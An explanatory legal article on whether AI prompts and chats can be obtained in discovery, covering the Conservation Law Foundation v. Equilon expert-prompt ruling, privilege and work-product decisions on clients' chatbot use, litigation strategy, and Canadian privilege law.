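Rule 26(b)(4) protects drafts of the report and most communications between the expert and the party's lawyers. The exceptions are communications about the expert's pay, facts the lawyers provided that the expert considered, and assumptions the lawyers provided that the expert relied on. An expert's other papers get much less protection. The rule's drafters explained in 2010 that an opponent can still obtain notes of an expert's tests and ask what the expert discussed with people other than the lawyers.

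### How the expert's team used AI

The Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, sued in July 2021, alleging that the companies behind a petroleum storage terminal in New Haven had not prepared it for flooding and severe storms. *Shell Wins AI Disclosure Ruling* (Donovan, 2026), an article that a critic of Shell drafted with help from ChatGPT, reports that Shell Oil itself left the case in February 2025. The November ruling therefore bears the name of a remaining defendant, Equilon Enterprises, which trades as Shell Oil Products US.

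CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, to testify about what Shell knew of the risks of climate change and when it knew. The evidence was somewhere in the many documents the defendants had produced. Oreskes and her research assistant, the computational scientist Alexander Kaurov, used generative AI to find it. By CLF's account and Oreskes's testimony, they worked in four steps:

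1. Oreskes and Kaurov discussed what to look for, such as documents about sea-level rise.
2. Kaurov ran the searches with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 models, which he reached through Microsoft's Azure cloud service.
3. The model returned lists of Bates numbers.
4. Oreskes read the documents on the lists and formed her opinions.

Kaurov probably wrote the prompts, although Oreskes helped decide what to search for. Oreskes testified that she used "AI as a sieve" and that it generated nothing in her report, which she served in May 2025.

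The expert used an enterprise tool on a server that CLF said it rented only for the case. Shell had complained that giving its confidential documents to an outside AI platform broke the protective order, but the parties resolved that complaint in April 2026, according to Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026). The tool's privacy terms did not affect the dispute over the prompts.

### The magistrate judge's order

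In December 2025, the defendants asked the court to make CLF produce the AI material or, failing that, to punish it for not preserving the material. CLF gave Farrish three reasons to refuse, and he rejected them all in a short docket entry.

CLF argued that an expert's prompts were outside the scope of discovery. Farrish answered that "an expert witness's methodology is fair ground for discovery" (quoted in Volokh, 2026, *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery*). How Oreskes reduced Shell's documents to a manageable set was part of her methodology.

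Farrish cited one earlier decision for this, *Macchia v. ADP* (2024), and CLF later objected that the case did not involve expert discovery. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) calls the precedent for the order thin. Precedent about AI is thin, but the rule's drafters supported Farrish's reading in 2010, when they explained that the protections in Rule 26(b)(4) do not stop an opponent from examining how an expert developed an opinion.

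CLF's second argument was that the prompts were "notes". The parties had agreed by email in August 2024 to limit expert discovery, and the agreement did not mention AI. *Court Rules Expert’s AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) quotes the agreement as excluding "expert notes, drafts, or communications" made while drafting the report. Farrish held that an agreement must be "quite clear" to keep relevant material out of discovery, and that a prompt was not obviously a note.

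A prompt may record what a researcher wants to find, as a note does, but Kaurov's prompts also determined which documents the model presented to Oreskes. The result is still odd, because the agreement also covered communications among experts and consultants. An email from Oreskes telling Kaurov what to search for might therefore be protected, while the prompt he wrote from it is not.

Finally, CLF said it had nothing left to produce, because Oreskes had used "search terms" rather than prompts and CLF had already disclosed them. A court normally accepts a party's word that documents do not exist, unless the opponent has evidence to the contrary. Shell had such evidence because Kaurov had used the word "prompt" in his sworn declaration.

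A keyword search for "sea-level rise" finds documents containing that phrase. A language model needs an instruction, which could be to list every document that discusses sea-level rise, or only those suggesting that Shell ignored it. Both instructions contain the same search term, but the second would leave out documents that help Shell.

*When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (The Initial Report, 2026) points out that Farrish did not decide whether the prompts were work product. CLF's argument about notes relied on the parties' agreement, not on Rule 26(b)(3). A work-product claim would probably have failed too. In *Republic of Ecuador v. Hinchee* (2013), the Eleventh Circuit held that the general work-product rule did not protect a testifying expert's own notes or his emails with other experts. That decision does not bind a court in Connecticut, but it fits the drafters'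 explanation.

### The objection and the November ruling

CLF had until 1 June to revise its discovery responses. That day, it instead filed an objection with Oliver and asked him to suspend the order, which he did on 3 June. Shell opposed the delay, arguing that "AI is not entitled to any special, unwritten discovery rules" (Kim, 2026, *Shell Says Enviro Group Can't Delay Handing Over AI Prompts*).

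CLF repeated its earlier arguments and added others. The most substantial was that Farrish had applied the broad relevance test for ordinary discovery instead of part (ii) of the expert rule, which covers only facts or data the expert considered. CLF argued that the prompts had filtered documents but played no part in forming Oreskes's opinions. It also said that Shell had asked for the prompts only by email and had never served a formal request that the court could enforce. In June, Minerva26 thought this procedural argument was the most likely to succeed.

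Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that Oliver overruled every objection and affirmed the May order in full. As a second, independent ground, he held that "the basis" of an opinion, which the report must give under part (i) of the rule, includes the AI prompts the expert's team used to select documents for her to read.

This ground meant that Oliver did not need to decide whether Oreskes had "considered" the prompts. It also weakens CLF's procedural argument, because a party must disclose the basis of an expert's opinion even if no one requests it. In any case, CLF had answered Shell's emails with signed objections and had not complained in any of them about the lack of formal service.

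Oliver's reading seems right for a historian's opinion about what a company knew. Such an opinion depends on the record as a whole, and a biased selection of documents could change it even if the historian read every selected document carefully. CLF could reply that the basis of her opinion is the documents she read, not how she found them. Shell also has its own documents and can search them for any she missed. Without the prompts, however, Shell could show that she had missed a document but not whether her method was designed to miss it. Oliver's reading would be less convincing for an engineer who used AI to find a textbook formula that anyone can check.

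Koebler (2026), in *‘Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault’*, describes an expert who used ChatGPT to write a report defending the manufacturer 3M in a $61 million lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. If an expert gives a chatbot the conclusion and asks for the reasons, the prompt will show this even if the finished report does not. Oreskes testified to a much more limited use of AI, and neither judge found that her selection was biased.

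The ruling may not apply to every prompt an expert writes. Farrish's order covers "any" prompts that Oreskes or her team used in producing the report, but both judges' reasoning is about selecting documents. An expert who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot for editing could argue that the exchange is a draft, which Rule 26(b)(4) protects. The hardest disputes may concern experts who ask a chatbot to write their analysis, because those prompts both reveal the method and produce a draft.

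### The incomplete record

CLF has until 18 December 2026 to comply, but it may have little to hand over. It told Shell in August 2025 that "no experimental prompts were stored". In December 2025, Kaurov declared that he had used prompts and outputs interactively and "did not export or preserve a complete native prompt/output log". By June 2026, CLF's position was that no log existed in any form.

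The May order requires CLF to disclose any further prompts it has or, if it finds none after a diligent search, to confirm that in a signed response. If the response later proves untrue, the court can impose sanctions. Farrish did not find that more prompts existed or that CLF had acted in bad faith, and he imposed no sanctions in May.

A diligent search would have to go beyond Kaurov's own computer. Minerva26 notes that Microsoft may keep prompts and outputs for a time to monitor abuse, so CLF should ask Microsoft for copies. CLF dates the searches to between March and July 2025, so any temporary copies have probably been deleted by now. Kaurov's code is more promising. He reached the models through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, so a saved script might contain the wording of his instructions.

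If the prompts are gone, Shell has two ways to ask for a penalty. Rule 37(e) covers electronic records that a party should have preserved but lost through a lack of reasonable care. Best Law Firms' *Are Your Expert’s AI Prompts Discoverable?* warns that such losses can lead to adverse jury instructions, but under this rule the party must have meant to deprive its opponent of the records before a judge may tell jurors to assume they were unfavourable. If the loss was merely careless, the judge can only repair the harm, for example by letting Shell present evidence about the missing prompts.

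Oliver's second ground may be more dangerous for CLF. If the prompts belonged in Oreskes's report, Shell can invoke Rule 37(c)(1), which bars a party from using information or a witness that it failed to disclose properly, unless the failure was justified or harmless. Shell would not have to show bad intent. CLF could answer that no court had required an expert to disclose AI prompts when Oreskes served her report, which is a good reason not to exclude her testimony. An expert who discards prompts after November 2026 will find it harder to make that argument.

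Kaurov and Oreskes can still describe their searches from memory, but a summary will not show the exact wording. Even with the exact wording, Shell may not be able to repeat the work, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. An expert should therefore also save the outputs, the full instructions, each revision, and the model's version and settings. Farrish's order names only prompts and queries, but the lists of Bates numbers would show more directly what the model selected.

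Mayer Brown worries that such demands will be burdensome when experts use AI interactively and revise their prompts many times. But saving a log automatically takes little effort, and a complete log can help the expert. If Kaurov had kept his, CLF might have been able to prove that his instructions were neutral. Mayer Brown recommends specifying in the expert's hiring agreement what they must keep, before they write any prompts.

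### Preparing a case and producing evidence

Spencer Fane reconciles the May order with the rulings that protected parties' own chats by distinguishing two uses of AI. Using it privately to think through a case is protected, but using it to produce evidence or opinions for the court is not. Oreskes was also thinking when she decided what to search for, but CLF wants the court to rely on the results, so Shell may test how she reached them.

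A consulting expert is a good test of this distinction. A party hires this kind of expert for advice and does not plan to call them as a witness. Under Rule 26(b)(4)(D), an opponent ordinarily cannot discover what the expert knows or thinks. The main exception applies when exceptional circumstances make it impracticable to get the same facts or opinions elsewhere.

Suppose the client with the collapsed roof has 3,000 photographs of the building work and hires two engineers. The first will testify about why the roof fell, and she uses a chatbot to pick out the photographs worth studying. Under Oliver's ruling, she has to disclose her prompts. The second gives the same chatbot the same prompts, but only to advise the client's lawyer on whether the claim is worth pursuing. Because the second engineer will not testify, the builder ordinarily cannot get his prompts. If he was the only engineer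 to examine the broken beams before a contractor removed them, the builder might obtain some of his findings, but that would not justify disclosing how he sorted photographs that both sides have.

The distinction does not depend on whether the person who typed the prompt will testify. Kaurov was an assistant, and the order covers his prompts because he was working on Oreskes's report. Lawyers' prompts can lose protection in a similar way. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) describes an order in a copyright case that protected prompts drafted by lawyers if no testifying witness had used them, but required the party to produce those its lawyers had given to investigators or client witnesses to use.

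The answer is less clear if the consulting engineer's work reaches the testifying engineer. Suppose the lawyer sends her the consultant's list of the 50 most important photographs, and she studies only those. She must disclose the photographs she considered. The builder could argue that the consultant's prompts are also part of the basis for her opinion because they determined what she saw, as Kaurov's did for Oreskes. The client could reply that the consultant was never on her team and that Rule 26(b)(4)(D) still protects him. Oliver's ruling does not settle this, but the client can avoid the problem by having the testifying engineer choose from all 3,000 photographs herself.

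## Litigation strategy after the rulings

Most people who use AI in a dispute are not expert witnesses, and their lawyers have to advise them before courts have ruled on their situation. The most common recommendations US lawyers have published since July 2026 are to consult a lawyer before using AI on a dispute and to use a tool whose contract keeps the conversation confidential. Some rulings support consulting a lawyer first, but no court has yet tested whether using such a tool preserves attorney-client privilege.

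Much of the July advice responded to *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, a Massachusetts ruling by Judge Squires-Lee. *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (Costello and Tierney, 2026) dates the ruling to 16 June. Epstein Becker Green's *Powerful Tool but Not an Attorney* gives the facts. In May 2025, Earl Wade Shealy received a letter from Seaside about a possible default on a promissory note. He sent the letter and the deal documents to his romantic partner, Debbi Fields, who used ChatGPT to analyse them and draft a reply. Shealy had a lawyer for the transaction, but neither he nor Fields consulted one. Squires-Lee held that neither Fields nor ChatGPT was Shealy's "representative" under the work-product rule, and ordered him to produce the exchanges.

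Lawyers disagree about how far this ruling reaches. Epstein Becker Green concludes that AI use is protected only if counsel directs it. Jonathan Handler, quoted in Day Pitney's *Work product privilege doesn't protect AI docs created by girlfriend* (2026), thinks the court applied traditional principles to a new question, whether a romantic partner can be a representative. His reading fits the judge's conclusion, which covers queries "by a party's romantic partner" (quoted in New England Biz Law Update, 2026). But she also relied on the fact that counsel had not directed the queries, and that reasoning would apply equally if Shealy had typed them himself.

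### How much authority the advice has

*Generative AI, Privilege, and Discovery* (Borden, 2026), a memorandum to clients dated 31 July, contains the longest list of recommendations. These include AI policies, training and help with AI contracts, which Borden's firm, Clarion AI Law, sells. He leaves out the June rulings from Texas, New York and Massachusetts. This omission matters when he writes that work-product protection "turns on counsel's direction", because Dorfman protected Tate's chats without such direction.

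Borden includes *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a ruling that most client alerts about *Heppner* overlook. In that case, a federal court in California held that prompts lawyers had written to investigate copyright infringement by ChatGPT were opinion work product. Lawyers who write the prompts themselves can cite this decision, but only a judge's passing remark supports protecting prompts that a client writes at a lawyer's request.

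| Advice | Authority | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A client with a lawyer should not analyse a dispute alone in a consumer tool | *Heppner* denied both protections and *Shealy* denied work product, but *Tate Group* protected most of the chats as work product | Holdings, which conflict on work product |
| Do not type a lawyer's advice into a consumer tool | Rakoff's footnote on waiver of privilege | An additional ruling in *Heppner* |
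| Have the lawyer write the prompts | *Tremblay* | Holding |
| Have the lawyer direct the client's use of AI, to keep privilege | Rakoff's comment about a lawyer's agent | Passing remark |
| Use an enterprise tool, to keep privilege | None | Untested |
| Keep a separate account for litigation, and state counsel's direction in the prompt | None | Untested |

### Warning clients early

A warning about chatbots works only if the client receives it before using one. AALRR's *Court Rules Client’s AI Communications Were Not Protected by Attorney-Client Privilege* (2026), which the California firm published on 10 August, tells clients not to use generative AI on a legal matter before consulting counsel. Someone who has never hired a lawyer is unlikely to see this advice in time. A company can reach its staff sooner by putting the warning in its AI policy.

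Staff also create records long before anyone expects a lawsuit. *Defining the Discoverability and Privilege of AI-Generated Materials* (Boxer, Delgado and Borneman, 2026) describes an employee who has an AI tool build a timeline of a difficult negotiation from his emails. Two years later the parties litigate over the contract, and the company has to produce the timeline, including mistakes that nobody caught. Work-product protection doesn't apply because the employee wasn't preparing for litigation. The paper recommends writing prompts as if someone may read them aloud one day, checking the answers, and naming files so that their origin is clear.

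Once there is a dispute, the lawyer needs to give the client specific instructions about AI. Spencer Fane recommends telling clients at the outset which tools they may use for the case, and with which settings and materials. The lawyer's own advice is the first material to exclude, a lesson DLA Piper (2026) drew from Rakoff's footnote. A client who doesn't understand a letter from her lawyer can ask the lawyer, rather than a chatbot, to explain it, and that exchange is privileged under ordinary rules.

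Spencer Fane also suggests a dedicated account for litigation. This should make it easier to show why the client wrote each chat, and it reduces the chance that a chatbot that remembers past chats will repeat trial strategy in an unrelated conversation. But the account is only evidence of purpose. If the client with the collapsed roof had prepared her income forecast for the bank in an account called "Litigation", she would still have had to produce it.

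### Direction from counsel

A client's prompts should meet even Rakoff's test for work product if a lawyer genuinely requested them, although no court seems to have applied the test to such prompts yet. To argue for privilege, lawyers rely on his passing remark that a chatbot used at counsel's direction might count as a lawyer's agent.

Quinn Emanuel recommended in May that lawyers direct, instruct and supervise their clients' use of AI, and document its purpose. The firm was still representing Heppner then, so it had an interest, on his behalf, in how readers understood the decision. The recommendation is conventional, and could not have helped him once the firm had conceded that it had not directed his use of AI.

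Loring, Lee and Ryan (2026), in *Same Week, Different Frameworks*, published in March, set out what a lawyer should be able to show a judge:

- a written instruction to use the tool for a specific task in the case,
- the contract terms on training and confidentiality,
- prompts that open by naming the matter, the lawyer and the purpose,
- practices for keeping and logging the chats as work product,
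- log entries stating that the client worked at counsel's direction.

Documents saying that a lawyer directed the client's AI use won't help if the lawyer didn't really direct it. Bloomberg Law warns that asserting that an output was "for counsel's use" will fail on its own, and that direction must be "genuine, documented, and meaningful". The company in the 1995 *Adlman* case lost because it could not prove that its accountants were working for its lawyer at the time. A sentence in a standard engagement letter saying that all the client's AI use is "at our direction" has the same weakness. A lawyer who asks for a dated list of calls with a supplier before Thursday's meeting, and then uses the list, has much better evidence.

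The lawyer also cannot supply the direction retroactively. Boxer and colleagues say that the structure must exist from the outset, "not after a subpoena arrives". Mondaq's *Think Twice Before Asking ChatGPT About Your Legal Case* suggests that clients state in their prompts that they are acting at counsel's direction. The statement is useful if it is true, but a client who adds it on her own initiative creates a false record that her lawyer may have to correct.

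Even a genuine instruction from a lawyer may not be enough to establish privilege. It doesn't change a consumer tool's privacy policy, and under *Kovel* a court may ask whether the lawyer needed the tool's help. Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith, points out that no court has endorsed the agent theory and urges lawyers to "think long and hard" before directing clients, rather than their own offices, to use AI this way. If a court rejects the theory, the lawyer will have told the client to create a record that the opponent may be able to read.

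Given Lanphear's caution, a safer arrangement is for the client to email the facts to the lawyer, who then runs the AI tool. The email is privileged in the ordinary way, and *Tremblay* supports treating the lawyer's prompts as opinion work product. However, the client pays for work she could have done herself. If she does use the tool, it makes sense to keep the lawyer's instruction in a short note that contains no strategy, because the lawyer may have to show the note to a judge to prove that she used the tool at the lawyer's direction.

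### How much an enterprise contract helps

Nearly every firm recommends enterprise tools, but they disagree about how much protection the contract provides. Cleary Gottlieb expects courts to distinguish easily between the public tools in *Heppner* and *Warner* and closed systems, which keep users' data from outsiders. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* says enterprise services have much stronger confidentiality protections. DLA Piper writes more cautiously that such tools minimise the risk of waiver but may not remove it, and Mondaq's article says they are likely to strengthen a privilege claim without guaranteeing it.

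Loring and colleagues call an enterprise contract the strongest structural response available, but warn that without records of what the lawyer directed, it amounts to "compliance theater". They acknowledged in March that no reported decision had tested the contract's effect, and later rulings have not tested it either. The expert's team in *Conservation Law Foundation* used a rented cloud service, but the dispute concerned the expert's methods. Tillman had a Business-level account, but that dispute concerned a protective order.

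An enterprise contract answers Rakoff's objection that Heppner's exchanges were not confidential, but not his objection that Claude is not a lawyer, which he thought was enough to defeat the privilege claim. The contract alone would therefore probably not make a client's solo chats privileged, though it could be decisive if a lawyer directed the work. Sidley's *Generative AI and Privilege* similarly suggests that using AI in a confidential environment, at counsel's direction and for legal advice, may fit the traditional elements of privilege more closely.

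A contract should also help a client who types in something her lawyer told her, because Rakoff based his finding of waiver partly on Anthropic's consumer terms.

The contract adds less protection for work product than many lawyers suggest. Rakoff's test depends on counsel's role, regardless of the software, and under the adversary test in *Warner* and *Morgan*, even using consumer tools did not waive protection. The *Morgan* court treated the distinction between enterprise and consumer tools as legally consequential, as Boxer and colleagues say, but only for the opponent's confidential documents.

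### Preserving chats

Anyone who reasonably expects a lawsuit generally has a duty to keep relevant records, including AI chats they may want to delete because an opponent might read them. Companies carry out this duty through a litigation hold, an instruction to staff not to destroy material that may matter in the case. Borden advises companies to extend these holds to prompts, outputs and logs, including those in personal accounts and browser-based tools.

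Believing that a chat is work product does not justify deleting it. A party may withhold a protected document, but a judge can't check the claim of protection if the document is gone. The claim can also prove that the party had a duty to preserve the chat. A litigant who says she wrote a chat on 5 September because she expected to be sued will find it hard to argue that she had no duty to preserve it that day.

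Deliberately deleting records is much riskier than losing them carelessly, because Rule 37(e) allows its harshest sanctions only against a party who meant to deprive the opponent of the records. Someone who clears her chat history the day after reading about *Heppner* gives the opponent strong evidence of that intent. Destroying records to obstruct a federal criminal investigation is also a crime.

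Borden's recommendation that lawyers keep "represented clients' solo AI use out of the file" could mislead a client about preserving chats. It is sensible as advice to stop clients from creating such chats. Once a relevant chat exists, the lawyer has to make sure the client keeps it, and then decide whether there is a ground for withholding it.

Chats can also disappear without anyone deciding to delete them. An article on Mondaq advises companies to find out where their AI chats are stored, including browser histories, vendor portals, exports and connected software, and to make sure the chats can be collected. It also recommends tools with retention limits, and Borden wants contracts under which the provider does not retain inputs. These measures help protect confidentiality, but a company that uses them must switch off automatic deletion or save its own copies when it is under a litigation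 hold.

A protective order can conflict with the duty to preserve evidence by requiring a party to delete the opponent's documents from an AI tool. The parties should settle the timing of deletion in the order, for instance by allowing each side to keep a secure copy of the relevant chats until the case and any appeals are over. Loring and colleagues add that a litigation hold should state whether employees may use AI to summarise the documents it covers. If they may, the company should log what they do.

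### Asking for an opponent's chats

Standard discovery requests in 2026 had already begun to demand every prompt, output and activity log connected with the lawsuit, according to Loring and colleagues. Gilbarco's demand of this kind failed, and Fischer quashed a similarly broad subpoena in *Assini*. Spencer Fane advises lawyers to aim instead at information that work-product protection doesn't cover. Three kinds of request have some support:

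- **The tool's name**, where the other side has used it with confidential documents, as in *Morgan*.
- **The documents uploaded**, particularly those under a protective order, as in *Tate Group*.
- **Chats from before the user expected litigation**, or chats written for another purpose, which the Florida ruling in *Fontainebleau* leaves open to discovery.

The third is usually the most valuable, because it can produce a person's own account of events, written before there was a case to prepare. It works best when it specifies dates and a subject. For example, a buyer suing over late deliveries might ask for the supplier's chats about the delivery schedule between March and August, when the delays occurred.

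A request must also concern the claims in the case. Borden cites *New York Times Co. v. Microsoft Corp.* (2024), in which the court refused to make the newspaper disclose its use of outside AI tools because OpenAI's fair-use defence called for scrutiny of OpenAI's conduct, and the newspaper's was irrelevant. Questions about how the other side's lawyers used AI to find documents face a similar obstacle. WilmerHale's *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026) reports that on 30 June the federal court in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* treated AI document review like earlier software-assisted review. The firm concludes that courts still resist "discovery on discovery" unless there is evidence of a specific failure to produce documents.

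A broad demand also invites the same demand in return. Spencer Fane reminds lawyers that the doctrine protecting their client's chats will protect the opponent's too, but the two sides may not be equally exposed. If an employer demands all of a former employee's prompts, she can ask for the prompts of the managers who dismissed her. The employer's lawyers can rely on *Tremblay* for their own prompts, but a manager who asked a chatbot how to word a dismissal probably wasn't preparing for litigation. Before sending the request, the employer's lawyers should find out what its managers typed.

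The opponent has a stronger case for disclosure if the user relies on a chat as evidence. In *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, music publishers produced about 5,000 pairs of prompts and outputs that supported their claims. Lanphear recounts that the court refused to order them to produce all the rest. But when the publishers planned to call a witness to testify about a later investigation, they had to produce the prompts the witness had used, including ones written by lawyers, and the results. Borden notes that they had to produce unfavourable results too. In *T.B. v. Big Brothers Big Sisters* (2025), a New York court ordered production of a whole ChatGPT exchange after the plaintiff's lawyer disclosed part of it at a deposition.

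Depositions are also a cheap way to find out whether there is anything worth requesting. A lawyer can ask whether the witness used AI to discuss the events and, if so, which tool, when, and with which documents. The Texas Lawbook describes a business owner who answers such a question honestly and then sees an AI-assisted account of an accident become central to the opponent's case. After *Tate Group*, however, an owner who wrote the account because he expected a claim could admit using AI and still object to producing the text.

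Witnesses should be careful about rereading their AI chats before testifying. Under Rule 612 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may order a party to show the opponent a document that a witness used to refresh their memory, if justice requires it. A chronology that the lawyer has checked is safer to read than a long conversation full of guesses about the case.

A subpoena to the provider makes most sense as a second step, when the user has lost the chats or there is good reason to doubt the user's answers. *Assini* suggests that such a subpoena does not get around work-product protection. Because the provider may delete its copies, an opponent who suspects that chats are missing should raise the problem with the judge quickly and ask for a narrow subpoena covering particular dates.

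### Protective orders and choice of court

Spencer Fane recommends that an AI clause in a protective order restrict uploads of the other side's documents and address discovery requests about AI use. For example, the parties could agree not to seek prompts that each other's lawyers or employees wrote to prepare the case. The clause should mention AI expressly, because CLF's agreement to exclude "expert notes" did not keep its expert's prompts out of discovery. The parties should also negotiate the clause before exchanging documents, because adopting it later can't undo earlier uploads.

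Favro's *Protecting Privilege and Work Product in Discovery After Heppner and Warner* treats *Heppner* as the safer guide, even in states or districts where courts have been friendly to AI users. It advises lawyers to keep confidential information out of tools with terms like Anthropic's consumer policy, direct AI document review, and record how they supervise outside providers. HaystackID, which published the article, sells document review services and so has a commercial interest in the subject, although the article leaves strategic decisions to clients and their lawyers.

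Borden also suggests asking for an order under Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Under such an order, a disclosure connected with the case does not waive privilege or work-product protection, in that case or in other proceedings. This helps if a party hands over a protected chat by mistake. The order would probably not protect advice that a client typed into a consumer tool before the lawsuit, and it can't make an unprivileged chat privileged.

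Spencer Fane's prediction that differences between state and federal courts will "matter enormously to forum strategy" seems overstated for now. People often use a chatbot before they know where a case will be heard, defendants may have little say in the forum, and one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind another. Even choosing Rakoff's court would not guarantee his approach. The National Law Review cites *Felder v. Warner Bros. Discovery*, in which a court in the same federal district held in December 2025 that material a client had created without AI was protected work product.

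The rulings could still decide a party's choice between two otherwise suitable courts, especially if one side already has damaging AI chats. In other cases, Loring and colleagues advise lawyers who litigate around the country to assume that the strictest standard applies.

### One demand letter, four ways of using AI

On 1 September, an executive receives a letter demanding $2 million under a personal guarantee of her company's debt. The lender says it will sue her if she doesn't pay. That week she asks an AI tool to build a timeline of the negotiations and find weaknesses in the claim. She does this in one of four ways:

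- (a) She has a lawyer but uses a consumer tool without telling him.
- (b) She has a lawyer but, without telling him, uses an enterprise tool whose contract bars training and restricts disclosure.
- (c) She uses the same enterprise tool after her lawyer asks in writing for the timeline and analysis.
- (d) She has no lawyer and uses a consumer tool.

In the table, "decided" means that a court has ruled on closely similar facts, and "uncertain" means that the entry is a prediction. *Warner*, *Morgan* and *Tate Group* share a column for privilege because the courts in those cases did not rule on it.

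| | Privilege under *Heppner* | Privilege under *Warner*, *Morgan* and Texas law | Work product under *Heppner* | Work product under *Warner* and *Morgan* | Work product under Texas law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Alone, consumer tool | No (decided) | Probably not (uncertain) | No (decided, in a criminal case) | Probably (uncertain) | Yes (decided, provisionally) |
| (b) Alone, enterprise tool | Probably not (uncertain) | Probably not (uncertain) | Probably not (uncertain) | Probably (uncertain) | Probably (uncertain) |
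| (c) At counsel's written direction | Possibly (uncertain) | Possibly (uncertain) | Probably (uncertain) | Probably (uncertain) | Probably (uncertain) |
| (d) No lawyer | Very unlikely (uncertain) | Very unlikely (uncertain) | Could go either way (uncertain) | Yes (decided) | Probably (uncertain) |

In (a), the result for work product depends heavily on the court. Schwegmann and Barnes observe that Tate "did much the same thing" as Heppner, yet Dorfman protected most of Tate's chats. The executive's case is civil, so in federal court she can rely on the words "by or for another party" in Rule 26(b)(3). But Lanphear notes that *Morgan* does not resolve what happens when a non-lawyer who has counsel acts alone. In a Massachusetts state court, she would have to distinguish *Shealy*, which also began with a letter about an unpaid debt. She could point out that she typed the prompts herself and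 that a party doesn't need to be her own representative.

The better contract in (b) changes little. It makes her chats more confidential, but they are still not communications with a lawyer or, under *Heppner*, work that a lawyer requested. If the account belongs to her company, its administrators may also be able to read what she writes, which would be a serious problem if she and the company later blamed each other for the debt.

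Variant (c) gives her the best chance of keeping both protections, and Loring and colleagues consider it the case that matters most to practitioners. Her lawyer's request should make the timeline work product even under Rakoff's view. To claim privilege, she would argue that the tool, like the accountant in Kovel, helped her give her lawyer information he needed. The lender could reply that she was able to write a timeline without AI, and no court has decided how much need for the tool she must show. If she instead used a consumer tool at her lawyer's direction, she would also have to overcome Rakoff's confidentiality objection.

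Oddly, she may get more protection for her work in (d), without a lawyer, than in (a). *Warner* and *Morgan* protect a self-represented litigant's preparation, and the demand letter shows that she expected a lawsuit. A judge who followed Rakoff could refuse protection because no lawyer asked for the material, or could accept that she was doing a lawyer's job herself. The Texas rule covers a party's own preparation, although Tate's company had lawyers. None of this is a reason to go without a lawyer, since she would then have no privileged way to get legal advice.

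These answers apply only to what she wrote after the letter arrived. Suppose that in June, before there was any sign of a dispute, she had also asked the tool whether the guarantee was a sensible business risk. That chat would not be work product in any of the four variants, and the lender could ask for it by date and subject. From 1 September, she would also have to keep it.

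## Canadian and Québec lawyers' reading of the rulings

Canadian lawyers are studying the US rulings partly because they have none of their own. In June 2026, The Probater's *Preserving Solicitor-Client Privilege in the Age of Generative AI* said the issue had apparently not yet reached a Canadian court. No Canadian ruling on privilege in AI chats had surfaced in English-language sources by early December, although an unreported decision or one in French is possible. According to the Commercial Litigation Blog, Canadian rulings on AI have so far concerned misuse, such as false citations. Law360 Canada's *U.S. decision suggests using generative AI may endanger privilege* reports that opposing lawyers have begun to demand transcripts of AI chats at discovery, so disputes over them are probably coming.

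The Montréal lawyers Sébastien Caron and Dany Guimond-Valcourt drew lessons for Canada in *AI, privilege and litigation strategy*, published in *Canadian Lawyer* on 13 July 2026. They think *Heppner* and *Warner* only appear to conflict, because both depended heavily on their facts. In their view, the two most important questions now are how someone used an AI tool in a legal matter and "whether the right tool was paired with the task".

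Their first question fits the rulings well. Heppner lost partly because he worked without direction from his lawyers, while Warner was preparing her own case. Their second question goes beyond what either judge decided. Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy, but, as the International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split* points out, neither ruling dealt with enterprise tools.

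Britain offers better support on the second question. JD Supra's *AI and Legal Privilege* explains that remarks in a UK case, *Munir*, suggest that putting privileged material into an open AI tool waives privilege, while using a closed tool does not necessarily do so. Canadian courts do not have to follow those remarks.

### The Canadian protections

Solicitor-client privilege is the Canadian equivalent of attorney-client privilege. Letourneau (2007), in *Content of Solicitor-Client Privilege in Canada*, traces it to Elizabethan England. There it was a rule of evidence, based on respect for the lawyer's oath and honour, that let a witness refuse to answer questions in court. The Supreme Court of Canada has since made it a substantive right, which clients can also rely on outside court. Caron and Guimond-Valcourt note that lawyers now widely regard it as quasi-constitutional.

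*Canada v. Chambre des notaires du Québec* (2016) shows what that status means in practice. Federal tax authorities could demand client documents from notaries, who give legal advice in Québec much as solicitors do elsewhere. The Supreme Court found the scheme unconstitutional as applied to notaries and lawyers. *Constitutional Protection of Solicitor Client Privilege* (2016) quotes the Court as saying the privilege must remain "as close to absolute as possible". Mondaq's *The Supreme Court protects accounting records of lawyers from the CRA* reports that it also told courts to adopt "stringent standards" to protect the privilege.

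In Québec, the corresponding protection is professional secrecy, which section 9 of the province's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms guarantees. Professionals legally bound to secrecy may not reveal confidential information confided to them because of their profession unless the person who confided it consents or a law expressly allows it. Bich-Carrière (2025) explains in *Secret professionnel et communications privilégiées* that professional secrecy gives immunity from testifying and also has substantive aspects beyond the law of evidence. After *Chambre des notaires*, JD Supra's *Legal advisers' files are not archives* concluded that the rules for Québec lawyers and notaries match solicitor-client privilege in the other provinces.

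Litigation privilege, the nearest Canadian equivalent of work product, is a separate protection. The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Blank v. Canada (Minister of Justice)* (2006). Sheldon Blank, who represented himself, wanted the government's files on its failed prosecution of him and his company under fisheries and pollution rules. Justice Fish held that litigation privilege covers a document only if its dominant purpose is litigation. He chose this test over "substantial purpose", which would have protected more documents, because he saw the privilege as a limited exception to full disclosure.

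Fish also wrote that litigation privilege applies to all litigants, "whether or not they are represented by counsel", and that confidentiality "is not an essential component". Lawyers preparing for trial routinely collect information from outsiders who do not expect confidentiality, and Fish observed that the privilege covers this information too. Caron and Guimond-Valcourt are therefore wrong to say that all the Canadian protections "ultimately rest on confidentiality", although this is true of solicitor-client privilege and professional secrecy.

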